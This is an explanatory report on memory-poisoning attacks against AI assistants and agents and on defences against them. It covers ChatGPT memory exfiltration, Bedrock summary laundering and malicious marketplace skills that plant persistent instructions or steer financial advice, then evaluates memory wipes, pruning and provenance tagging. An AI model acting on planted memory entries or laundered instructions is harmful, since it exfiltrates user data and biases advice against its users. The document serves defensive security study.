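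Other accounts are less precise on these points. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, refers to more than 50 companies. The correct number is 31, and 50 is roughly the number of prompts. (Microsoft's post gives "over 50" prompts in its summary and 50 in the main text.) The OECD entry also classifies the attempts as harm that has already occurred. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the instructions as permanently skewing recommendations, an effect Microsoft did not measure. Search Engine Journal opens with the story of the finance chief as though it had happened.

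### Demonstrations against real products

Researchers have traced a memory entry from a web page to a later session by playing both attacker and victim. An early example is Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024 by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. That May, he had reported to OpenAI that a website could get ChatGPT to save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue and not a security concern.

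A month later, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration. A web page planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, and from then on, even in new conversations, the app sent everything the user typed and every reply to an outside server. In September, OpenAI released an update to the app that blocked this way of sending data out. The update did not stop websites from writing to memory, and in 2026 Pulipaka and colleagues could still plant false memories in ChatGPT.

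A year after Rehberger's post, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tested a different point of entry. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, describes a travel assistant the team built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for making agents. The service summarizes each session when it ends and can keep the summaries for up to a year. Later sessions load them as part of the agent's system instructions.

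The researchers demonstrated laundering in a commercial service. Acting as the user, they asked the assistant to read a web page with hidden text. The text was aimed at the model call that would later write the summary, so a user who read the whole conversation would have seen no sign of the attack. The summary then contained the attacker's instructions, presented as one of the session's goals. When the user came back several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly and also sent the details to an outside server.

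Unit 42 did not turn on Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional protection against such attacks, and Unit 42 does not consider the result a flaw in the platform. Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning Guardrails on. The article does not report any change to the service or any test with Guardrails on. The demonstration therefore applies most directly to developers who keep the default summary instructions and add no protection.

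A more recent case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco discusses MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the agent's memory. It has since been disclosed and fixed. The attack reached stored memory and other instructions that the agent trusted. Habler warns that a single poisoned entry can spread to other users and to subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task.

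The security firm Forcepoint published another demonstration in August 2026. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, hidden text on a web page led a travel assistant to store a fake booking service as a trusted fact. In Forcepoint's example, the user asks a month later for help with a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the fake service. The companies in Microsoft's study wanted a similar result, but Forcepoint staged every step of its demonstration.

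### Skills that leave instructions behind

Some real attempts go further than asking an assistant to remember a name. Users of OpenClaw can install add-ons, called skills, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Other people write these, unlike the skills that HERMES writes for itself from experience. A skill can contain plain-language instructions as well as code, and some skills change the files that OpenClaw reads every time it starts.

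*From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), a report by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes an agent skill called devinism, billed as the first AI religion. Its installer adds reminders to two files that define the agent's personality and its rules for dealing with others. These reminders may remain after the skill is deleted, so the agent would keep reading them. The skill's author calls it a "benign memetic virus" meant to show how ideas spread between agents.

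Another skill, wake-up, invites agents to join a "collective consciousness". It tells the agent to contact the author's website every four hours for new instructions and to recruit other agents, and the site records who recruited whom. VirusTotal thinks it may be an art project or a social experiment. But *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, includes wake-up among the 49 (about 2%) it classifies as likely malicious, as a skill that poisons agents' memory with content its author controls.

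These skills were publicly available, so they are more than laboratory demonstrations. But neither VirusTotal's account of the two skills nor the audit's count of malicious ones shows how many agents changed their behaviour or whether anyone suffered a loss. The user also has to install a skill, and installing it gives its author much more access than a supplier gets by sending an invoice.

### Agents that handle money

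The cases closest to commercial steering also come from ClawHub. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found two skills that used agents for their authors' financial gain. The first, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the author's website before answering any financial question, and to always use the links supplied, which could earn the author a commission.

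The author could change the advice at any time by editing the list, without touching the agent again. None of this depended on memory, so an operator who wiped the agent's notes but kept the skill installed would still have received the same biased advice.

The second skill, letssendit, had agents pool their cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this fraud and refers to several confirmed launches, but does not say how many agents were involved or how much money was lost.

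ClawHub was already scanning skills after the first reports of malicious ones in February, but both of these got through. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts, and ClawHub announced in June that NVIDIA would help with screening. In both cases, the skill's author influenced agents through installed instructions. A limited search of reports published since mid-2026 found no case of one trading or negotiating agent changing another's stored memory, either by planting a claim or by shaping the other's experience.

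### How widely do attackers use it?

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services firm Conscia, thinks attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, which followed Forcepoint's warning, he says that most of the examples come from security researchers, so organizations have some time to prepare.

Microsoft, by contrast, describes the promotional version as already widespread. Both views can be right if Kasabji means use by criminals, since Microsoft's cases all came from ordinary businesses. Criminals may have little reason to use the method while they have easier ways to steal, but many firms may be willing to ask an assistant to remember their name.

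Kasabji's judgement is an informed opinion, not the result of a survey, and he explains why cases could go unnoticed. Such an attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account, so ordinary security tools may not detect it. Its effect can also appear weeks later, in a conversation with no visible connection to the original web page.

The same article mentions gradual influence only as a prediction. Rob O'Connor, a security chief at the technology firm Insight, expects attackers to move from obvious manipulation towards small shifts in recommendations, spread over many interactions to avoid detection. The slow-drift attacks described in Homeland Security News Wire were all simulated.

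### Why patient shaping would be hard to see

Two kinds of field evidence are missing. The first is a measurement of how a planted entry affects people's choices over time. Someone would have to follow users whose assistants saved a promotional entry and similar users whose assistants did not, and compare their choices over several months. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to do this, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

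There is also no documented case of a counterpart shaping an agent over many sessions. Such cases may not exist, if current agents learn too slowly for shaping to be worthwhile. But the methods that uncovered the other cases would probably miss one too. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", and ClawHub's scanners look for malicious skills, but a supplier that stages a few early deliveries uses no suspicious words and installs nothing.

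## What does wiping memory buy, and what does it cost?

A memory reset deletes all or part of an agent's stored notes or returns them to an earlier state. It can undo a counterpart's influence even when every note is true, because nobody has to decide which notes are misleading. It can therefore help against both planted entries and staged experience, but it also deletes what the agent has learned about its user and its honest partners.

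### Ways to forget

A full wipe empties the store once, usually after someone has noticed a problem, while a scheduled wipe empties it at set intervals. If the packaging agent's operator wiped its notes every quarter, the agent would start each quarter with no record of what a case of packaging costs, and the supplier would have to teach it again.

Expiry removes each entry when it reaches a certain age. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion instead. If a supplier sold to an agent every week and the agent's records expired after 18 months, the record would hold about 78 orders from then on, with new orders replacing the expired ones. The supplier would have to keep treating the agent the same way to maintain its influence, but it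 would never have to rebuild that influence from an empty record.

Decay keeps old entries but gives them less weight. The trust score that Sarker and colleagues used works this way. If each update gives the old score a weight of 0.8 and the new rating 0.2, that rating's weight falls to about 0.02 after ten more games. One unusual event soon stops mattering, but a supplier that behaves the same way every week keeps its score.

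Rollback restores an earlier version of the agent's memory, so the operator has to know which version was still sound. If the problem is a false note about an approved supplier, the operator can restore the version from the day before the note was written, though the agent loses whatever it has learned since. If a supplier has instead built a relationship with the agent through real deliveries, the operator has no single date to go back to.

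Selective deletion removes only the entries that someone objects to. It keeps the most memory, but it works only if that person finds all of those entries, and planted entries often leave copies.

An agent can also run a session that writes nothing to memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat can't create or update memories, although the user can let it read existing ones. If a Gemini user turns off Personal Intelligence for one chat, the replies stop drawing on past chats, but Google may still save the new chat and use it to personalize another. An entry that a counterpart planted earlier may therefore still affect a temporary chat in ChatGPT, and material planted during the Gemini chat may affect other chats.

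### What users can control in current assistants

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all let users see and delete at least part of what they remember. The table is based on the vendors' help pages, and the details for Claude come mainly from Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| Assistant | What users can view | What they can delete | How they can suspend memory | Chat that writes no memory |
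|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary or a list of saved memories | Single items, or everything in the summary | Turn memory off | Temporary chat |
| Claude | A list of topics | Single topics, or everything | Pause memory | Incognito chat |
| Gemini | Past chats and saved instructions | Chats and instructions | Turn memory off | Temporary chat |
| Copilot | A list of saved memories | Single memories, or all of them | Turn saved memories off | Temporary chat, in Microsoft 365 |

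OpenAI notes that the summary users can view may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT can also list sources below a reply, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email, though this list may not include everything that influenced the answer. The list could still help a user trace an odd recommendation to an entry planted by a website button. A company investigating its employees' Claude accounts has less evidence, because Anthropic's audit log doesn't record individual members' edits to their memory.

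Suspending memory has different effects in different products. While Claude's memory is paused, Claude doesn't read or write to it, and conversations from that period aren't added later. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and then on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from chats still in the history. Microsoft warns that turning off Copilot's memory doesn't delete what the assistant has already saved. A full reset of Claude's memory is permanent, so a user who might want it back has to export it first.

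Vendors also keep copies of chats that aren't saved to memory. Google keeps them for 72 hours, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. These copies matter for privacy but give a counterpart no influence over later chats.

### What a wipe misses

Deleting information completely often takes several steps because it is stored in several places. A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a fact has to remove the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any mention of it in the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can survive the deletion of the chat it came from. Claude's older memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary, so the new one adds a step for users.

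According to Google, for example, if a user disconnects an app such as Gmail but keeps the chats, Gemini may still use what those chats contain. If the user deletes the chats but leaves the app connected, Gemini may find the information in the app again. Microsoft (2026) explains that users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can delete what it has inferred from their chat history by switching off a setting, but if they switch the setting back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted memories.

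A counterpart's material can therefore return after a wipe without the counterpart doing anything more. Suppose the packaging price has crept up to €14.00 and the operator deletes all the agent's notes. If the agent then checks recent invoices to decide on an opening offer, it will find €14.00 again. Calendar entries, saved skills, stores shared with other agents and those agents' own notes can also bring material back.

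The supplier also keeps its own records. After a wipe, it still knows which opening quote worked and how long it took to persuade the agent, so it may be able to do so faster next time. It can also misdescribe the past. If it claims that the two sides agreed in spring on €13.50 a case and a minimum order, an agent without notes cannot check the claim.

### How often would an operator have to wipe?

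Even if a wipe did remove everything, the operator would have to decide how often to do it. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A counterpart gives up k per session for s sessions to shape the agent, then gains g per session until the next wipe. If the operator wipes every R sessions, and R is greater than s, the counterpart's profit over one cycle is

profit = g × (R − s) − k × s

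Shaping pays only if

R > s × (1 + k/g)

With k = 1, s = 10 and g = 2, the threshold is 15 sessions. The same formula gives a threshold of about 168 rounds for the extorter in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example.

Wiping also costs the user something. If the agent needs 5 sessions to relearn the user's facts and preferences, the costs and benefits look like this:

| Sessions between wipes | Counterpart's profit per cycle | Share of sessions spent relearning |
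|---|---|---|
| 12 | −6 | 42% |
| 15 | 0 | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 30 | 17% |
| 52 | 74 | 10% |

To make shaping unprofitable, this operator has to wipe memory so often that the agent spends more than a third of its sessions relearning. Less frequent wipes still limit the damage. Wiping every 30 sessions holds the counterpart's average profit to 1 per session, whereas it would approach 2 without any wipes.

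The operator would have an easier choice if the agent learned about its user much faster than a counterpart could shape it. But both speeds probably depend on how readily the agent learns from its notes. If shaping also took 5 sessions, the threshold would be 7.5 sessions, and an agent whose memory was wiped every 7 sessions would spend 71% of them relearning about its user.

If the counterpart gets better with practice and needs 6 sessions instead of 10, the threshold drops from 15 to 9. Wiping every 12 sessions would then no longer deter it.

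### Random schedules and fast shapers

A counterpart that knows when an agent's memory will be wiped can start shaping the agent right after one wipe and cheat just before the next, when the agent is about to forget. Wiping at random times prevents this last-minute cheating, but it can make shaping more attractive to the counterpart.

Suppose the operator wipes after each session with probability 1/R, so that the average interval is R sessions. A counterpart that starts shaping after a wipe then makes a profit on average if

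(1 − 1/R)^s > k ÷ (k + g)

The left side is the chance that the agent's memory survives all s sessions of shaping. With the same numbers as before, shaping benefits the counterpart once the average interval exceeds about 9.6 sessions, compared with 15 on a fixed schedule. If the operator wipes memory exactly every 12 sessions, the counterpart loses 6 per cycle, but if the interval is random and averages 12, it gains about 3 per cycle on average. Random intervals favor the counterpart because it can never lose more than 10 in a short interval but can gain far more in a long one.

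The operator could instead choose each interval at random from 8 to 14 sessions. Shaping would never be worthwhile, because every interval would be shorter than 15 sessions. The counterpart also usually couldn't tell which session was the last before a wipe. The agent would spend about 45% of its sessions relearning.

Schedules like these don't deter a counterpart that can shape the agent in one session. If s is 1 and the other numbers stay the same, the fixed-schedule threshold is 1.5, so the operator would have to wipe after every session, which amounts to having no persistent memory.

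Planting a false entry is the extreme case, because it may take only one contact and almost no effort. Wiping can then only limit how long the entry lasts. If memory is wiped every 12 sessions, an entry planted in a randomly chosen session can affect up to 11 later sessions, and 5.5 on average.

A wipe also empties the store, and most of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested were easiest to influence when their stores were empty. A counterpart that knows when the wipe happens can plant its entry right afterwards.

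### Forgetting who kept their word

The threat of losing later business gives a supplier a reason to behave well only if the agent remembers being cheated. Even tit-for-tat requires remembering the other player's last move, so forgetting can do harm despite Press and Dyson's theorem that a long memory can't beat an extorter that remembers one round.

Wiping memory weakens this incentive. Suppose, in another invented example, that the supplier can gain 20 once by filling a large order with defective stock. The agent then gives the supplier less business for as long as it remembers, which costs the supplier 2 per session. Cheating therefore pays if the supplier expects the agent to remember for fewer than 10 sessions.

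With random wipes, this means the average interval must be longer than 11 sessions. But in the earlier example, the operator needed an average below about 9.6 to deter patient shaping, so no random schedule would prevent both shaping and cheating. A fixed schedule doesn't solve the problem either, because the supplier can cheat in the last session before a wipe and lose nothing.

The conflict disappears if the temptation to defect is small enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 2 extra points once, then loses 2 points in every round of mutual defection that follows. An average interval of more than 2 rounds between wipes would be enough to deter defection. This argument comes from game theory, though, and how much language-model agents would lose depends on how well they use their records of past partners.

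Forgetting also hurts honest suppliers. After a wipe, a supplier with a year of reliable deliveries would have no advantage over a newcomer, so it would have less reason to deliver reliably. The agent would have no record to help it choose between them. In Fan and colleagues' simulated shop, an agent that chose at random would pick a fraudulent supplier about one time in four.

An operator could limit this loss by wiping only the agent's own notes and keeping a ledger of orders, prices and defects that the agent can read but not change. The agent could still reward good suppliers and avoid bad ones. But the ledger would also include the three staged early deliveries, so a supplier could still benefit somewhat from shaping the agent.

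### How much memory helps in tests

A wipe harms an agent's performance more if the agent uses its memory well. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether chat assistants can answer questions about earlier conversations. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o read the conversations directly. A wipe would probably have eliminated most of ChatGPT's correct answers, since it would have had to guess.

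ChatGPT scored higher, at 71.1%, when it ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger model doesn't guarantee better memory. These results are two years old, and OpenAI has since changed both its models and ChatGPT's memory.

Extra memories can also make a model less accurate. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when *LongMemEval* gave it only the conversations that contained the answers, but 60.6% when the history also included other conversations. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

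Agents also have to act on what they remember. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. A shopping agent, for example, may have to choose a stand that fits a television it bought earlier. In the travel tasks, people join a group trip one at a time and ask to share meals or hotels with those who joined before them. Agents with near-perfect scores on older recall tests completed few of these tasks.

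*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of providing memory to a GPT-5-mini agent. The study comes from the company that makes MemoryLake, one of the four. The table shows how often the agent reached the correct final result.

| Task | MemoryLake | Mem0 | Search over past text | Full history in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (40 tasks) | 22.5% | 20.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
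| Physics (20 tasks) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Web search (20 tasks) | 20.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping (150 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Travel (30 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, because there were few tasks and the confidence intervals overlap. Mem0's web search score comes from a rerun in which the researchers limited the length of each memory entry. Without that limit, its score was zero.

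In travel planning, a wipe would not reduce the number of completed tasks, because the agent completed none with any kind of memory. It could still make the plans worse, since they met between 27% and 53% of travellers' added requests. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* doesn't measure this loss, because all four setups gave the agent some access to earlier sessions. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), which used the smaller Qwen3-8B, the agent had little to lose from a wipe, because every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on the travel tasks, even with credit for partly meeting the requests.

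The 8-point gap between the agents with and without memory in Kong and colleagues' trade simulation is the most direct measurement here of what an agent loses when its memory is wiped. But the agent without memory effectively forgot everything after every episode. An operator would also need to know how quickly an agent recovers after an occasional wipe, which these benchmarks don't measure.

### Pruning instead of wiping

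An operator can also delete entries continuously and keep only those that seem most worth having. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested this with small models that run on local devices such as robots, where memory is limited anyway. Their system, CURATOR, scores each entry as follows:

score = (value − λ × harm) ÷ size

An entry has a high value if the agent is likely to retrieve it and it improves the agent's answers. CURATOR also favours entries that condense a long experience into a short lesson.

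The harm estimate has two parts. The first is higher for very specific entries from unrelated tasks. The second, about the source, depends on whether the entry came from outside, whether it resembles an instruction, and how often it has reinforced itself across sessions. λ sets how much harm counts against value. CURATOR removes the lowest-scoring entries when the store is full, and rejects entries from other agents if they score too low.

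In the main test, the researchers added four poisoned entries per run, modelled on earlier attacks such as MemoryGraft and MINJA. The agent used Qwen2.5-3B.

| Method | Store size | Task accuracy | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 287 KB | 52.8% | 75% |
| Remove the least recently used entries | 107 KB | 55.4% | 75% |
| Keep the most recent entries | 107 KB | 55.6% | 75% |
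| CURATOR without the harm estimate | 107 KB | 55.7% | 79% |
| CURATOR without the source part | 108 KB | 60.4% | 75% |
| Full CURATOR | 107 KB | 60.5% | 0% |

Removing more than 60% of the memory store by age or recent use had no effect on the attack. Keeping the entries that seemed most useful didn't help either. Injection success was near 80% because the attacker had written the poisoned entries to look useful. Only the versions that considered an entry's source reduced injection success to zero.

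Pruning also made the agent slightly more accurate. On cases where stale or overly specific memories could cause errors, accuracy rose from 29.4% when the agent kept every memory to 42.0% with CURATOR. Another pruning method did almost as well on overall accuracy, and the difference was within run-to-run variation. An agent that kept every memory and searched all of them was the most accurate, at 62.1%, but the attack succeeded against it every time.

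The zero injection success rate depends partly on how the test worked. Poisoned entries could enter the store only through CURATOR's check on outside material, and the check rejected all of them. When the attacker disguised the entries as the agent's own, injection success rose to 30% with fifteen poisoned entries. Wu, Ding and colleagues repeated the main comparison on two other small models and got similar results, but they did not test a large commercial model.

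CURATOR would probably keep an accurate note about a staged delivery. The agent would have written the note itself, the note would contain no instruction, and it would seem useful whenever the agent placed another order.

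## Does labelling each memory with its source help?

CURATOR kept out planted entries only when it took their source into account. A provenance tag records which source or channel a memory entry came from. How much the tag helps depends on how the memory system uses it and whether it stays with the entry when the agent rewrites the text.

### How tags work

The memory software tags each entry when it writes it, based only on the channel through which the content arrived. In Aegis, an open-source memory system, the user's messages and the system's settings get a trust level of "internal" or higher, while tool outputs, web pages and messages from other agents are labelled "untrusted". A program that writes to Aegis can give its content a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one.

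If the packaging supplier sends a document containing its false sole-source claim, the software tags the resulting entry as untrusted. It gives the same tag to an honest price list from the same supplier. Software can assign these tags automatically because they depend only on the source, not on whether the content is true. This means a true entry can get a low-trust tag and a false one a high-trust tag.

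Later sessions can use the tag to rank entries, filter them, or limit which actions the entries can justify. Ranking puts the supplier's claim lower in the search results, but the agent may still see it if little else matches. Filtering keeps out both the claim and the price list. Limiting actions lets the agent read both and mention them to the user, but stops it from placing an order or sending money because of them.

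### Plain false statements and content screening

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how well ranking by source protects an agent's memory. The study tested Aegis, a system built by Karunanidhi's employer, Quantify Labs, though several of the results are unflattering to Aegis.

The test used 120 questions from *LongMemEval*, the benchmark of questions about earlier conversations. Each question had its own store of about 250 exchanges between a user and an assistant. For each question, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it in ordinary words and reused key terms from the question. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and a planted exchange gave the number as 15. The planted text contained no instructions, and nobody adjusted it to make the search more likely to retrieve it.

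These 360 exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored material. For each question, the agent searched its memory and answered from the 15 best matches. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A planted exchange was the top match for every question, and planted text made up a fifth of all the matches retrieved.

Aegis screens every new entry in four stages. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies fixed rules to detect known kinds of injected instruction, and can use a language model to classify the text. It rejected none of the 360 planted exchanges.

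The same screening works fairly well against the attacks it was built for. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, it caught 83.2% of 250 indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. (The paper's summary pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to a version without the classifier, which caught 62.0%.)

Screening can recognize an injected instruction by its form, but a false number of playlists looks just like a true one, so screening can't reject it without already having the right number. Karunanidhi argues that any filter that examines only the content has this limit. A consistency check, like the one Gao and colleagues tested, can do more because it compares a new record with existing ones. But when two records conflict, it still needs some basis for choosing between them.

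### How much weight should the tag get?

Since screening let everything through, the only protection left in Aegis was its ranking. Leaving out smaller terms, such as an entry's age, the ranking formula is

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely the entry matches the request. Trust is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for internal ones, and w_s and w_t set how much each part counts. An untrusted entry outranks an internal one if its advantage in similarity is worth more than the trust it lacks:

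w_s × (untrusted similarity − internal similarity) > w_t × 0.7

Dividing both sides by w_s gives the margin that an attacker has to beat:

margin = 0.7 × w_t ÷ w_s

Quantify Labs shipped Aegis with w_t at 0.15 and w_s at 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The planted exchanges matched the questions so closely that they scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence, well above the margin and enough to outrank it. Accuracy with this setting was 31.7%, and chance could easily explain the difference from 30.0%. Favouring reliable sources also did little against Gao and colleagues' single harmful records.

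Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544. Planted text now came first for only 2% of the questions, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. An example with invented similarities shows what the new weights do:

| Entry | Tag | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer from the user | Internal | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
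| Planted false answer | Untrusted | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True answer from a website | Untrusted | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Barely related remark by the user | Internal | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

With the shipped weights, the planted answer ranks above the user's true answer. The raised weights reverse that order, but they also rank a barely related remark above the true answer from the website.

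Planted text still filled 8.8% of the places under the raised setting, so Karunanidhi's description of it as a hard exclusion of untrusted content is slightly too strong. The agent will read a planted entry if it beats the fifteenth-best trusted entry.

### When the best evidence comes from outside

In the tests so far, only planted text had the untrusted tag, so a system could do well by discarding everything with that tag. Karunanidhi ran two more tests to see what happens when honest content also has the tag.

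In one test, the store held the planted text, and another 18.7% of it was honest but irrelevant exchanges tagged as untrusted. The raised weights increased accuracy from 31.67% to 70.00%. This increase overstates the benefit, because the weights also reduced clutter by pushing the irrelevant exchanges down the ranking.

The other test had no planted text, but the exchanges that contained the answers had the untrusted tag. The agent got 85.83% of the questions right without ranking by source and 4.17% with the raised weights. With those weights, the search returned none of the evidence the agent needed for any of the 120 questions. The agent almost always said that it didn't know, which is safer than a confident wrong answer but no more useful.

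Few agents get all their evidence from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent that gets 10% of its evidence from such sources would become unable to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. By that estimate, the packaging agent would lose nearly all its answers about prices, because nearly everything it knows about them comes from its supplier. A rival's cheaper quote would also arrive by email and be tagged as untrusted, so the raised weights could hide the evidence that would expose an inflated price.

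Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead. The search would limit how many places untrusted entries could take and reserve some places for them, so that neither trusted nor untrusted entries could crowd out the other. Nobody at Quantify Labs has built or tested this yet.

Planted text took three of the 15 places in the existing tests, so such a quota would have changed nothing if set at three. Planted text would also still compete on similarity with honest outside evidence for the places reserved for outside evidence, and in these tests it always ranked first. A quota would therefore protect trusted evidence better than it would protect a rival's quote.

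These results come from one memory system and one answering model. The attacker made a single attempt without checking whether it worked, so a more persistent attacker might do more damage.

### How an entry loses its origin

Ranking, filtering and gating all depend on accurate source tags, but laundering can make a tag wrong. Suppose the agent reads the sole-source claim on the supplier's web page, then writes in its end-of-session summary that the company buys its packaging from this supplier. The software records the agent as the author and gives the note the agent's own level of trust, so a month later nothing in the note distinguishes it from company policy.

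*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other routes. A trusted tool can repeat outside content, as when a company's internal search returns a copy of the supplier's page. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that the entries seem to confirm one another.

An agent's memory may misrepresent where content came from with little sign of this in the agent's behaviour. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had the small model Qwen2.5-3B summarize outside content for tasks in simulated office, banking and travel applications. In 99.0% of the malicious cases, the summary presented the outside content as something like the user's own history or an established procedure. The agent carried out the unauthorized action in only 8.3% of cases, so a test that counted only actions would have missed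 most of the misleading summaries.

Asking the model to mention the source in its summary didn't help. With such summaries and no other defence, the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 21.9% in these tasks and from 86.7% to 96.7% in a set of 30 invented attacks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the software has to store the source tag separately from the text and check it before the agent acts.

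### Binding authority to origin

Louck developed a system called TMA-NM that records each memory's source when it stores the memory. The source determines what the memory can justify. Memories from the user or a trusted tool can justify consequential actions such as payments, but memories from outside content can't. The agent's own notes can inform its reasoning.

A new entry inherits the origin of its least trusted source, so a summary of a web page remains untrusted however the agent words it. A tool's output likewise inherits the origin of its least trusted input.

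An agent can still use an untrusted value if two independent trusted sources confirm it. Two services that share an owner or get their data from the same place count as one source, and extra copies of an untrusted claim do not count as confirmation. The agent can also use the value for one specific action that the user approves. If the supplier emails a new bank account number, the agent could pay into that account once the company's supplier register and the bank had both confirmed the number, or once the user had approved paying that amount into that account.

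Louck compared this with simpler defences on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation records | 0% | 47% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

A defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, which control how data flows within a single session, did no better than no defence because it treated the stored memory as clean.

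TMA-NM allowed all the legitimate actions that two independent trusted sources had confirmed. When fewer than two had confirmed an action, it prompted the user. How often it interrupts the user therefore depends on how often a second source exists, which Louck did not measure in real companies. In a separate test where trusted sources could not confirm actions, the agent's task success fell from 96% to 77%. The check takes about a millionth of a second.

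The 0% follows largely from the design, because the test software tagged every entry with its correct origin and the gate blocks any consequential action that depends on an unconfirmed untrusted value. The result shows that the rule works when the tags are correct and that it does not block confirmed actions. It is much weaker evidence that a company could tag every channel correctly.

The same applies to the formal proof. It covers all 3,270 states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation. Louck extends the argument to larger systems partly by hand. In a further test, TMA-NM ran with the memory system Mem0. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 runs without the defence and in none of 96 with it. Mem0 rewrote the entries, but TMA-NM kept its record of their origins outside the text.

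When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The gate also covers only consequential actions, so if the manufacturer asks the agent which supplier is best, the planted claim can still influence the answer.

### A firewall for summaries

Xu and colleagues start from a similar principle, which they call non-amplification. A summary can preserve information from its sources but can't give it more authority than the least trusted source had. Their firewall, PPMF, records one of six trust levels for each entry, from unknown to system.

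Before the agent acts, the firewall compares the details of the action, such as the recipient or account number, with the entries in memory. If several match, it uses the least trusted one. It then requires a minimum level of trust that depends on the action's risk. Outside content is enough for reading a page, but a purchase, an email or a password change needs a recorded confirmation from the user.

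Without a defence, 93.3% of the 30 invented attacks succeeded when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories. All 20 attacks in a small web environment, where the agent's actions changed data on a server, also succeeded. The firewall stopped every attack in both sets and allowed all 17 legitimate actions. Xu and colleagues also adapted 3,680 web pages from a browser-security benchmark. A prompt filter let through 60.9% of the attacks on those pages, while the firewall stopped them all.

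This test setting is idealized too, since every legitimate action came with a recorded confirmation. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often the firewall would interrupt a real user, or whether users would start approving requests without reading them.

The firewall's protection is roughly as reliable as its records. Xu and colleagues tested it with faulty records. When 20% of the entries had no recorded source, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went ahead fell to 81.4%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and understating the risk of 10% of the actions let 11.2% through.

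### Are derivation records enough?

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, keep a record of which earlier entries the agent was using when it wrote a new one. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the old entry influenced the new one. MemLineage also signs every entry and adds it to a log that makes later tampering visible. A new entry inherits its risk as follows:

risk of new entry = highest risk among its sources with a weight above the threshold

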